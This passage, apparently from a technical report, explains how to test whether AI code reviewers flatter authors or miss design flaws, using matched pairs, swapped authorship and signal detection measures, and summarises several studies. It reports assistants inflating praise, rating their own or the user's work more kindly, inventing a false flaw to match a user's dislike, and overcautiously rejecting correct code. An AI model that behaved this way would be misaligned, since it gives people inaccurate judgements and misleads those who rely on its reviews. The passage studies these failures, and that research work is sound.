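An older experiment tested something closer to pure detection. Saad and colleagues cite a study by Liu and others in which an early version of ChatGPT found 15.6% of 180 known refactoring opportunities when given a generic prompt. It found 86.7% when the prompt specified the type of refactoring and narrowed the code to search.

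### Design trade-offs in the Linux kernel

The most recent evidence comes from *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, October 2026). Developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, discuss proposed changes, called patches, on public mailing lists. Zhou and colleagues used these discussions to identify 79 design trade-offs in 72 groups of related patches.

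In one example, a patch had to clear a large block of memory. One existing function does this quickly, while another pauses regularly to let other programs run. Both clear the memory correctly, and the better choice depends on how the system is set up.

Zhou and colleagues told the review systems to look for design trade-offs but didn't say where to find them. Three other models compared each finding with the trade-offs that human reviewers had raised, and gave full marks for an exact match and half marks for a partial one. On a sample of 100 comparisons, the models' marks correlated closely with people's (0.945).

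The best existing system was Sashiko, which the Linux Foundation developed to review kernel patches. Zhou and colleagues compared it with their own system, DesignLore, which can consult design decisions from kernel discussions from 2021 to 2024. They ran both systems with Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, and three models released in 2026.

| Model | Sashiko, recall | Sashiko, F1 | DesignLore, recall | DesignLore, F1 |
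|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.363 | 0.213 | 0.411 | 0.259 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.357 | 0.218 | 0.409 | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 0.509 | 0.255 | 0.649 | 0.297 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.228 | 0.115 | 0.304 | 0.160 |

The F1 scores understate how well the models did. Each group of patches has about one trade-off on the answer list, so a review that raised that trade-off and four other sensible concerns would have a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of only 0.33. Recall is more informative. It varied widely between models, and even the best combination earned only about 65% of the available marks.

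DesignLore's results suggest that checking for specific concerns helps models notice worse design. The system uses past discussions to list possible concerns, then checks each one against the code. Its recall was 0.411, compared with 0.207 when Zhou and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Luna consult the same material without this procedure. The procedure replaces one open search with a series of specific questions, the kind the DeepSeek models answered best. However, Zhou and colleagues never tested it without the past discussions, so the list and checks may not be enough by themselves.

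Stronger models may do better. This study used GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 only to prepare the test and grade the reviews.

### What this means for a matched pair

Even under neutral instructions, the result of a matched-pair test can depend on whether the model compares the two versions or rates each one alone. A forced choice shows both versions, so their differences point towards the flaw, while an absolute rating of the degraded variant gives no such help. A model might choose the base design every time and still score both versions 8 out of 10, because it missed the flaw when it saw the degraded variant alone. An experimenter could easily conclude that the model noticed the flaw and scored it kindly.

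A neutral question about a single design can help explain why a model doesn't mention a flaw. The experimenter shows the degraded `OrderProcessor` alone and asks, "Does this class have more than one responsibility?" The experimenter also asks this about the base design, to catch a model that always says "yes". If the model answers correctly about both versions, it can recognise the flaw. If it doesn't mention the flaw in an open review, the experimenter still has to find out whether it overlooked the flaw or noticed it and said nothing.

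## Does the judgement change with whose work the code is said to be?

An assistant may recognise a flaw when a question names it, yet leave it out of an open review to spare the author's feelings. An experimenter can test for this by changing only what the prompt says about who wrote the code. Because the code and the question stay the same, any change in the average score can't be due to the code.

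### Blinded and swapped authorship

In a blinded review, the prompt names no author and the code contains nothing that identifies one. The experimenter removes identifying details from both halves of the pair, such as author tags in comments, copyright lines, e-mail addresses and folder names like `/home/maria/`. The experimenter also removes any comment about the author's experience, because such a comment can shift a verdict by itself. Each review needs a new conversation, because an earlier message may reveal who wrote the class.

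Blinding doesn't stop a model from assuming an author. People who paste code into an assistant have often written it themselves, so a model may treat anonymous code as the user's and be polite about it. Swapped attribution deals with this by naming a different author each time. The request might always be "Please review the design of this class and score it out of 10", preceded by one of these sentences:

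| Attribution | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Nobody named (blinded) | None |
| The user | "I wrote this class." |
| A colleague | "A colleague wrote this class." |
| A stranger | "Someone I have never met wrote this class." |
| The model | "You wrote this class." |

None of these sentences praises or criticises the code, unlike the leading prompts in which Fahad and colleagues asserted that the code was clean. Small additions can spoil the comparison by giving information beyond authorship, such as effort ("I worked hard on this class") or rank ("My manager wrote this class").

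Using several wordings for each author is safer, because a model may react oddly to one phrase. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses three wordings to attribute a multiple-choice answer to the user and three to attribute it to somebody else, such as a friend.

One of the four tests in Syco-bench, a public benchmark of flattery and deference, measures how much a model favours an idea when the prompt attributes it to the user. Scores on the four tests are only weakly related, so a model that sides with users in arguments may not favour their work. The experimenter therefore has to test attribution separately.

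### What else "I wrote this" can mean

"I wrote this class" also tells the assistant that it is talking to the author, who might be hurt by criticism. The assistant may infer that the user wants encouragement. It may also infer that the user is a beginner, since they need to ask, whereas "a colleague" suggests a professional. Any of these could raise or lower the score.

The experimenter can control for implied skill by stating the author's experience. Adding either "The author has programmed for six months" or "The author has programmed for fifteen years" to both the user's and the stranger's prompts gives four combinations. If the user's code still scores higher than the stranger's at the same stated experience, implied skill does not explain the difference. Adding "I only want to know what to fix" to every prompt should weaken any hint that the user wants praise.

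Some evidence suggests that a person's stated skill matters less than whether that person is the user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that users' stated opinions swayed models, but their stated expertise had a negligible effect. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which first-person opinions produced more sycophancy than third-person ones. But these results concern opinions about the right answer, and a programmer who says "I wrote this" has not given an opinion.

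### Two ways for authorship to raise a score

Suppose an experimenter shows both halves of many matched pairs to an assistant, sometimes as a stranger's work and sometimes as the user's. In the first imagined result, authorship raises both mean scores equally, as in the additive model:

| Stated author | Base design | Degraded variant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| The user | 9.5 | 6.5 | 3 |

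In the second, it raises only the score of the degraded variant:

| Stated author | Base design | Degraded variant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| The user | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The average rise is larger in the first table (1.5 points against 1), but only the second shows the assistant getting worse at telling good design from bad. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the user's base design would outscore its degraded variant about 98% of the time in the first table and 76% in the second.

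An experimenter who tested only degraded variants would see a rise in both cases and could not tell them apart. The change in the difference distinguishes them, since it is 3 − 3 = 0 in the first table and 3 − 1 = 2 in the second. It combines four noisy scores, so its standard deviation for a single pair is 2 points. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the average is 0.2.

The first pattern can still do harm, even though the assistant ranks the designs as well as before. If a team accepts any class that scores at least 6, the team would reject the degraded variant when that variant is described as a stranger's work and accept the same code when it is described as the user's.

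Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate work more favourably when it appears to be their own, especially when it is faulty.

### The 2023 feedback experiments

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested how stated authorship affects feedback on solutions to mathematics problems, 300 short arguments and 400 poems. Five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, first commented on each text with no hint about the user's view. They then commented again after the user had added "I wrote", "I did not write", "I really like" or "I really dislike" the argument, poem or solution.

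GPT-4 compared each new comment with the original and chose the more positive one. The "feedback positivity" of that sentence is the share of texts for which GPT-4 chose the new comment. Comments were often more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

In one example, the text argued that the sun looks white from space because its light contains all the visible colours. When the user liked the argument, Claude 2 called it strong and accurate. When the user disliked it, Claude 2 objected that sunlight does not contain a true mix of all visible wavelengths. The harsher review was no more honest than the kind one, because sunlight does contain that mix and Claude 2 had made up a flaw to match the user's opinion.

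Positivity measures how often comments became warmer, not how much warmer they became, so a score of 85% could reflect small or large changes. Sharma and colleagues also grouped "I wrote" with "I really like" as signs that the user favours the text, and "I did not write" with "I really dislike" as signs that the user doesn't. That suits a study of user preferences, but it mixes authorship with opinion, since people often dislike their own code and admire other people's. Because positivity compares two comments on the same text, it can show that leniency changed but not whether the assistant became worse at telling good texts from bad ones.

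### How much praise does the author deserve?

A kinder comment to a beginner isn't necessarily flattery. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, published in June, tried to measure only the praise that goes beyond what the user's contribution and ability justify. Their basic formulas are:

warranted praise = *α* × *σ*(*β*₀ + *β*(*V* − *E*))

excess praise = observed praise − warranted praise, or zero if that is negative

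*V* is the quality of the contribution and *E* is the level expected of that user, both from 0 to 1. The logistic function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so warranted praise rises when users beat expectations but can't exceed *α*. Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted the constants to human judgements of which responses overpraised the user. They did this separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, then combined the three excesses in a weighted sum.

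Suppose a class has a quality of 0.5. That is 0.3 above the expectation for a beginner with *E* = 0.2 and 0.4 below the expectation for an expert with *E* = 0.9, so the same warm comment could be fair to the beginner and excessive for the expert. This reasoning applies to encouragement, but a score out of 10 for the design should not depend on who wrote the class, unless the prompt asks how good it is for a beginner.

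The study covered arithmetic, chemistry, economics, moral reasoning and empty statements that sound profound. Users ranged from a five-year-old to a professor. The table shows how often responses contained excessive praise and how that changed when the user added "What do you think?"

| Model | All responses | Contribution alone | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
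| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The two conditions were the same size, so the first column should be the average of the other two. This holds for three of the models, but GPT-5.4's last two columns average about 11%, so one of its figures is probably wrong.

Asking "What do you think?" raised excess praise in every model, even though the question contains no claim about quality. An experimenter who asks it only when the user is the author would mistake the question's effect for an effect of authorship.

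Excess praise was rare in subjects where answers were clearly right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 0.3% of chemistry answers and 1.3% of economics answers, but 41.9% of moral arguments. GPT-5.4 overpraised 53.9% of moral arguments. The study included no code, but design quality also has no set of correct answers to check against, so the rate of overpraise in code reviews may be closer to the rate for moral arguments than to the rate for chemistry.

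Most of the excess praise was for the work, such as calling an ordinary argument nuanced, rather than for the person. In a code review, "This is a clean, well-structured design" is praise of the same kind, so deleting compliments to the programmer would remove little of the excess.

Praise also varied much less than it should have. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's responses into ten groups by how much praise was warranted under the formula. From the lowest group to the highest, warranted praise rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 to 8.12, while actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. By this standard, the model gave the weakest contributions about ten times too much praise and the best ones less than a quarter of what they deserved. The exact ratios depend on the fitted formula, but the weak response to quality is a problem of sensitivity as well as politeness.

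Judgements of excess are partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled responses without special training agreed with each other at 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and with the researchers at 0.45 on average. The study also always presented the contribution as the user's own, so it can't show whether the models would have praised a stranger's work less.

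### Twelve cues on fixed pairs of programs

*Bias in the Loop* comes closer to swapped attribution for code. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard took 5,352 pairs from an existing benchmark, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to a programming task (writing code, repairing code or writing tests). Judges had to choose the better answer. Of the study's twelve cues, one was the order of the answers, and the other eleven were notes in the prompt that described the two answers differently.

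The favourable or distinctive description always went with the first answer, and Zhao and colleagues published the accuracy for both placements of the correct answer. From these figures one can work out how often a judge chose the first answer:

share choosing the first = (accuracy when the first is correct + 100% − accuracy when the second is correct) / 2

With a neutral prompt on the code-writing task, Qwen3-4B chose the first answer 46% of the time and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B 58%. The table shows how many percentage points each note added to or subtracted from these rates.

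| Description of the first answer | Description of the second answer | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, constructive tone | Hesitant, somewhat negative tone | +9 | +34 |
| Refined revision | Original draft | +10 | +27 |
| Follows an expert handbook | Non-canonical approach | +4 | +19 |
| Detailed step-by-step reasoning | Conclusion only | +6 | +13 |
| By the well-known model AlphaCode2 | By an anonymised system | +1 | +5 |
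| By the judge's own model family | By a different system | +1 | 0 |
| 90% of developers preferred this style | No preference reported | −3 | −3 |
| Rich formatting and trivia | Plain presentation | −4 | −6 |
| Focuses on the final answer | Emphasises step-by-step reasoning | +1 | −12 |
| "Group: minority groups" | No group given | −3 | −13 |
| Extended, highly detailed | Concise | −7 | −29 |

Notes that named a model as the author had little effect, but notes that implied something about quality, such as "refined revision", had much more. This is a good reason to keep hints about quality out of attribution notes. The "minority groups" label is an exception, because it doesn't describe the code but still took 13 points off the first answer with the smaller model.

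These shifts barely changed how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-4B's accuracy, averaged over both placements of the correct answer, stayed between 69% and 73% with every note. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's stayed between 50% and 55%, which is close to guessing. Because that model could barely tell the answers apart, the notes largely decided its choices. They might have much less effect on a capable judge.

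Qwen3-4B produced a usable verdict in only 44% of cases and often wrote until it ran out of space. Zhao and colleagues left the other cases out of the accuracy figures, so its results cover only that 44%.

The published results for a GPT judge can't be independent measurements. Each GPT accuracy equals the Qwen3-4B accuracy for the same note, task and difficulty plus a constant for that column, except where the sum exceeds 97.50%, when the published figure is exactly 97.50%. For code writing overall the constant is 12.48 points, which turns 67.50% into 79.98% under the neutral prompt and 76.72% into 89.20% with the "refined revision" note. Two different models would not produce this pattern, so neither the rise from 80% to 89% nor the losses of 8 and 14 points with the "highly detailed" note are evidence about GPT.

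#### Do the judges repeat their own verdicts?

Zhao and colleagues also ran each case twice with an identical prompt in separate sessions. The table shows how often the two verdicts matched.

| Judge and prompt | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, neutral | 84% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B, "confident tone" note | 84% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, neutral | 59% | 66% | 50% |
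| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, "confident tone" note | 86% | 87% | 81% |

The note made the smaller model far more consistent but no more accurate. With the note, the model chose the first answer 92% of the time on the code-writing task. A judge that ignored the code and picked the first answer at random with that probability would give the same answer in two runs about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²). The model did so 86% of the time. High agreement between runs may therefore mean only that a judge follows the same irrelevant cue each time.

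The neutral figures also matter for swapped attribution. If a judge changes 41% of its verdicts when the prompt stays the same, a changed verdict after the author's name is swapped is weak evidence that the name made the difference. The experimenter needs repeated runs under each attribution to estimate how often verdicts change by chance. The GPT judge's repeat figures don't help here, because its overall rate is within 2.5 points of Qwen3-4B's in every condition.

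### Human reviewers favour senior authors

People also respond to who is said to have written the code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. The supposed author was either a Level 1 Engineer or a Principal Engineer, a much more senior rank. The description of the change ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". The study paired code with authors at random.

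Reviewers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it seemed to come from a Principal Engineer. The senior title raised ratings of the code by about 0.15 standard deviations and ratings of the author's competence by about 0.18. The reviewers' own rank made no significant difference to this effect. The title didn't affect how many comments they left, so counting comments would not have revealed the bias.

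Disclosed AI use had no detectable effect. The estimated effect on competence was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.06). Almost all participants (97.8%) themselves used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company that found a penalty, which came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. The experiment also did not check whether participants noticed the sentence about AI, so some may have overlooked it.

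The check on seniority was not much clearer. Only 48% of survey answers about the author's level matched the title on the screen. Butler and colleagues think that many people gave the level they inferred from the code, and the answers followed the quality ratings more closely than the titles. If some reviewers missed the title, its effect on those who saw it may be larger than the average effect across all reviewers.

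Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the analysis assumes that seniority has the same effect on all four. It therefore doesn't show whether the rise is equal for all code or larger for worse code.

Language models show a similar preference for senior authors, at least when they review research papers. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 machine-learning papers and changed one detail about the author at a time. Nearly all the models scored a paper higher more often under a senior investigator's name than under an undergraduate's. Most comparisons between universities were ties, but when the scores differed, the higher-ranked university more often got the higher one. With one model, QwQ-32B, 21.4% of papers that the conference had rejected became acceptances under a higher-ranked university, but most of those reversals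 would have happened anyway, since 17.5% became acceptances under a lower-ranked one.

A model can be biased by the name on a piece of work and still recognise quality. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers in which models reliably told better papers from worse ones. But they rated the same papers higher under the names of prominent male authors and elite institutions than without names, an advantage that blinding would remove.

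Whole-number scores can hide the effect of an author's name. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated an expected score from the probability that a model assigned to each possible rating. Ministral 8B, a small model, gave accepted papers the same whole-number score under a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked university in 94% of comparisons. The expected score was higher under the higher-ranked university in 69% of comparisons and under the lower-ranked one in 27%. These percentages count even tiny differences, so they show the direction of the bias but not its size. For code reviews, an experimenter who can't see a model's probabilities could average the scores from many runs.

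## Is the assistant unable to see flaws, or only slow to object?

Suppose an experimenter shows an assistant 100 degraded designs, one at a time, and asks whether each has a problem worth fixing. The assistant says yes to 30. It may have missed the flaws in the other 70, or it may have suspected many of them but wanted more evidence before objecting. Its answers about the matching base designs help distinguish these explanations, and signal detection theory provides the formulas. Psychologists developed the theory to study people's perceptual decisions under uncertainty, and several researchers applied it to language models in 2026.

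### Hits, false alarms and a threshold

The hit rate *H* is the share of degraded designs that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of base designs it flags. A high hit rate alone doesn't show that the judge can tell the two apart, because a judge that flags every design has a hit rate of 100%.

The theory assumes that each design gives the judge some amount of evidence of a flaw, and that the judge objects when the amount exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies because a sound class can look odd and a bad one can look tidy. In the simplest version, the evidence follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for base designs, and another with the same spread but a higher mean for degraded designs.

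Two numbers describe the judge. Sensitivity, *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the means. It is positive for a lenient judge and negative for a harsh one.

To get both numbers from the two rates, place zero at the midpoint. The base designs then have a mean of −*d*′/2 and the degraded ones a mean of *d*′/2. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, the rates are

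*H* = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)

*F* = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

The function *z* reverses Φ. It turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(2%) is about −2.05. Applying it to both equations gives *z*(*H*) = *d*′/2 − *c* and *z*(*F*) = −*d*′/2 − *c*. Subtracting one from the other leaves *d*′, and adding them leaves −2*c*:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

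This is close to the additive model of scores. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, *d*′ equals the deduction *b*. Extra leniency *L* raises every score, so fewer designs fall below the level at which the judge objects, and *c* rises.

### A mild assistant and a critical one

Take two imagined assistants:

| | Mild assistant | Critical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded designs flagged (*H*) | 30% | 60% |
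| Base designs flagged (*F*) | 2% | 50% |
| *z*(*H*) | −0.52 | 0.25 |
| *z*(*F*) | −2.05 | 0 |
| *d*′ | 1.53 | 0.25 |
| *c* | 1.29 | −0.13 |

The mild assistant is much better than the critical one at telling sound designs from degraded ones, though it objects less often. The critical assistant flags twice as many degraded designs, so an experimenter who tested only those would prefer it, but it flags sound designs almost as often. Its threshold is close to neutral. It seems harsh because it can barely tell the designs apart and flags about half of them all.

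With equal numbers of base and degraded designs, the mild assistant would be right 64% of the time and the critical one 55%. Accuracy understates how much better the mild assistant tells the designs apart, because its high threshold makes it miss many degraded ones. If it lowered its threshold until it also flagged half of the base designs, it would flag about 94% of the degraded ones. If the critical assistant raised its threshold until it flagged only 2% of the base designs, it would flag about 4% of the degraded ones.

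An objection from the mild assistant is worth taking seriously, because it is 15 times as likely to flag a degraded design as a base design. The critical assistant is only 1.2 times as likely to do so. Silence from the mild assistant is weaker evidence, since it also stays silent on 70% of degraded designs.

### Predicting the forced choice

The theory also predicts how often each assistant should be right in a forced choice. The assistant should choose the design that gives less evidence of a flaw. On average the degraded design gives *d*′ more evidence than the base design. As with two noisy scores, the difference between the two amounts has a standard deviation of √2. The judge chooses correctly whenever that difference is above zero, which has the probability

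Φ(*d*′/√2)

This is Φ(1.08), or about 86%, for the mild assistant and Φ(0.18), or about 57%, for the critical one. The threshold drops out of the formula, as leniency did in the additive model.

The prediction is useful because it could be wrong. If the mild assistant chose correctly only 57% of the time, either its yes-or-no answers would have overstated its sensitivity or something about the side-by-side question would have confused it. If it chose correctly 98% of the time, its yes-or-no answers would have understated its sensitivity.

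### Curves from graded ratings

A yes-or-no question shows how a judge behaves at one threshold. Scores out of 10 show several, because the experimenter can treat each score in turn as the cut-off for an objection. The mild assistant's scores might look like this:

| Score that counts as an objection | Degraded designs | Base designs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 30% | 2% |
| Below 7 | 60% | 10% |
| Below 8 | 85% | 31% |
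| Below 9 | 98% | 69% |

Each row gives a *d*′ of about 1.5, because only the cut-off has changed. In the second row, the mild assistant catches as many flaws as the critical one, but its false-alarm rate is 10% instead of 50%.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. A judge with no sensitivity produces a diagonal line, and a better judge's curve bends further towards the corner with all hits and no false alarms. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen degraded design scores lower than a randomly chosen base design, counting ties as half. This area is a valid summary even if the two distributions aren't normal, but if they are normal with equal spread, it equals Φ(*d*′/√2), the forced-choice prediction. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area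 of about 85%, slightly below the 86% of the smooth curve.

Graded ratings can reveal sensitivity in a judge whose plain answers hardly vary. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six families of small open models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Because the answers alone revealed almost nothing, Laubrock used the probability the model assigned to each answer word as a graded rating and calculated *d*′ from the area under the ROC curve. In some cases *d*′ was negative, meaning that the model generally assigned a higher probability of "AI" to human texts than to AI texts. A shifted threshold could not produce that result, because it does not change the order of the texts.

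### Hardware reviewers that reject correct code

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, November 2026) came close to a matched-pair test and reported both kinds of error separately. The code was in Verilog, a hardware description language, at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how data moves between a chip's storage cells at each clock tick. Each of the 114 pairs had a shared specification, a correct module and a buggy one. Of the buggy modules, 97 were real failures by code-writing models, and engineers had planted the faults in the other 17. A reviewer saw the specification and only one module from the pair, and had to answer "correct" or "buggy" or abstain.

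This test covered functional bugs, not design quality, so a model could excel at it and still judge cohesion and coupling poorly.

Together, the 12 models missed 59 bugs and rejected 325 correct modules. Eleven missed no more than 3.5% of the bugs, but false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. The models therefore erred mostly by being too harsh rather than too flattering.

GPT-4.1, an older model, missed 2 of the 114 bugs and rejected 67 of the 114 correct modules. Its hit rate was 98.2% and its false-alarm rate 58.8%, so

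*d*′ = 2.11 − 0.22 = 1.89

*c* = −½(2.11 + 0.22) ≈ −1.16

Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 4 bugs and rejected 2 correct modules, which gives rates of 96.5% and 1.8%:

*d*′ = 1.81 − (−2.11) = 3.92

*c* = −½(1.81 − 2.11) = 0.15

The same calculation for three more models makes the pattern clearer:

| Model | Accuracy | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.4% | 4 | 2 | 3.92 | 0.15 |
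| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 1 | 6 | 4.00 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 4 | 33 | 2.37 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.7% | 2 | 67 | 1.89 | −1.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2% | 30 | 47 | 0.86 | −0.21 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 have similar accuracy but make mistakes for different reasons. With a neutral threshold and the same *d*′, GPT-4.1 would have been right about 83% of the time. Llama would have gained almost nothing, because its threshold is already near neutral and it has trouble telling the modules apart.

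#### Why were they so harsh?

Mahmud read the false rejections and found three recurring causes. Models misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements not in the specification, or rejected legal constructs as a matter of taste. The prompt may also have contributed, because it included an instruction to reviewers not to assume that code was correct just because its syntax was valid, but no matching warning against inventing faults.

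*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports overcorrection that follows the same pattern. Five models judged a correct and a buggy Python solution to each of more than 700 tasks, and rejected correct code more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair. The paper calls these rejections "false negatives", which are false alarms in the terms used here. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports a similar effect outside code review. Across 60 versions of a judge, accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 98.3%, but the measure of leniency fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long one.

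Flattery may still be a problem in design reviews. These prompts presented the code as an anonymous item to check against a specification, and none came from a programmer hoping for praise. A design flaw is also easier to excuse than a circuit that gives the wrong output.

#### Real bugs and synthetic ones

Experimenters often make buggy code by changing a single operator or value in a correct program. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real bug and a synthetic one of this kind. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 synthetic ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions at almost the same rate in both runs, 22% and 21%, so a change in threshold doesn't explain the difference. With all the models pooled, *d*′ is roughly 2.4 for real bugs and 2.9 for synthetic ones.

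A synthetic bug is easier to notice than a bug in a module written by a model, because it changes one visible detail of otherwise good code, while the model's whole program looks plausible. If design flaws planted by a fixed rule are also easier to notice, a *d*′ measured on them overstates how well an assistant would do on a real project.

Six of the benchmark's original 120 pairs were mislabeled, and they accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses. In those six, the supposedly buggy module was equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. A design test would have the same problem if a degraded variant weren't really worse, because the judge would be right not to flag it.

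#### An imperfect check on the forced-choice prediction

Mahmud also showed the models both modules of a pair and asked which one met the specification. GPT-4.1's *d*′ of 1.89 predicts about 91% correct choices, but the model chose correctly in 73% of presentations. The models could also answer "tie" or "neither", so this was not a true forced choice, and GPT-4.1 answered "neither" 40 times, apparently out of 228. If it had guessed on those 40 and been right about half the time, its score would have been 82%. Its readiness to reject correct code thus affected the comparison too, which a question with only two possible answers would have prevented.

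### When a rate is 0% or 100%

Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs at all and rejected 15 correct modules. Its hit rate is 100%, and *z*(100%) is infinite, so the formulas give no usable answer. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a flag to each count and one design to each total:

corrected rate = (flags + 0.5) / (designs + 1)

Gemini's corrected rates are 114.5/115 and 15.5/115, which give a *d*′ of 3.73 and a *c* of −0.76. Any comparison should apply the same correction to every judge. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it lowers *d*′ slightly, to 3.78, and gives a *c* of 0.13. After correction, the two models are about equally sensitive, and the four-point gap in their accuracy comes almost entirely from their different thresholds. These estimates are rough because, with 114 pairs, the standard error of *d*′ is about 0.3 for Claude and 0.5 for Gemini.

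The correction makes the numbers finite but can't recover what the test failed to measure. A judge that flags all of 10 degraded designs gets a *z*(*H*) of 1.69, while one that flags all of 114 gets 2.62 only because there were more designs.

*d*′ is most misleading for a judge that approves everything, as Qwen did under the leading prompts about Feature Envy. In a matched-pair test, such a judge has the same corrected rate for base and degraded designs, so its *d*′ is exactly zero whether or not it can detect flaws. An experimenter who gets this result needs graded ratings or a forced choice. Ratings may not help if they hardly vary. In the hardware test, Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence in 224 of its 228 verdicts.

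A ceiling on hits can also make it impossible to tell a change in *c* from a change in *d*′. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria. Each recommendation was correct or broke exactly one criterion, and the evidence of the error was always visible. The study varied the level of detail in an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. In the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew longer.

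Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the threshold with no loss of detection, which may be right. But a model that flags 96% of correct recommendations and 100% of faulty ones barely distinguishes between them. If the model caught all 57 errors in each condition, the corrected *d*′ would fall from about 2.2 to 0.7. A pure shift in threshold would have raised *z*(*H*) as well as *z*(*F*), but the errors were not subtle enough to leave the hit rate room to rise.

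### When flawed designs vary more than sound ones

The formulas for *d*′ and *c* assume that the evidence from base and degraded designs is equally variable. This may well be false, because some design flaws are glaring and others are almost invisible, which would make the evidence from degraded designs more variable.

A rating curve can test the assumption. Plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) for every cut-off gives a straight line if the distributions are normal. Its slope, *s*, is the spread for base designs divided by the spread for degraded ones, so equal spreads give a slope of 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, made such plots for three small models answering factual questions. Correct answers were the signal, and the probability a model assigned to its own answer was the evidence. The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, compared with about 0.8 in studies of human memory.

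Slopes this low would considerably narrow the gap between the two imagined assistants. With a slope of 0.52, if the mild assistant lowered its threshold until it flagged half of the base designs, it would flag only 71% of degraded designs instead of 94%. That is still more than the critical assistant's 60%. At a slope of about 0.38, both pairs of rates could come from one judge using two different thresholds. The claim that the mild assistant discriminates better therefore holds only if the spreads are not extremely unequal.

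A measure called *d*ₐ allows for unequal spreads:

*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*)]

(Cacioli's printed version multiplies *z*(*H*) by *s*, which would be correct only if *s* were the inverse ratio.) The forced-choice prediction becomes Φ(*d*ₐ/√2). With a slope of 0.52, it is 69% for the mild assistant and 59% for the critical one, instead of 86% and 57%. One pair of rates isn't enough to estimate the slope, so an experimenter who has only yes-or-no answers should be cautious about comparing judges with very different thresholds.

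### Does pressure move only the threshold?

The theory is most useful if politeness pressure changes *c* but not *d*′. Studies of language models suggest this is roughly, but not exactly, true for some kinds of pressure.

Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts in a study came from an AI, which should change their readiness to answer "AI" (the criterion, *c*) but not their ability to recognise AI texts (*d*′). Across 72 comparisons, *c* moved by 1.19 on average. *d*′ moved by only 0.14, in no consistent direction, though the change was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72. Changing the order of the two answer options moved *c* by 0.78 on average. The criterion therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so it makes little sense to call a model lenient without saying how the question was asked.

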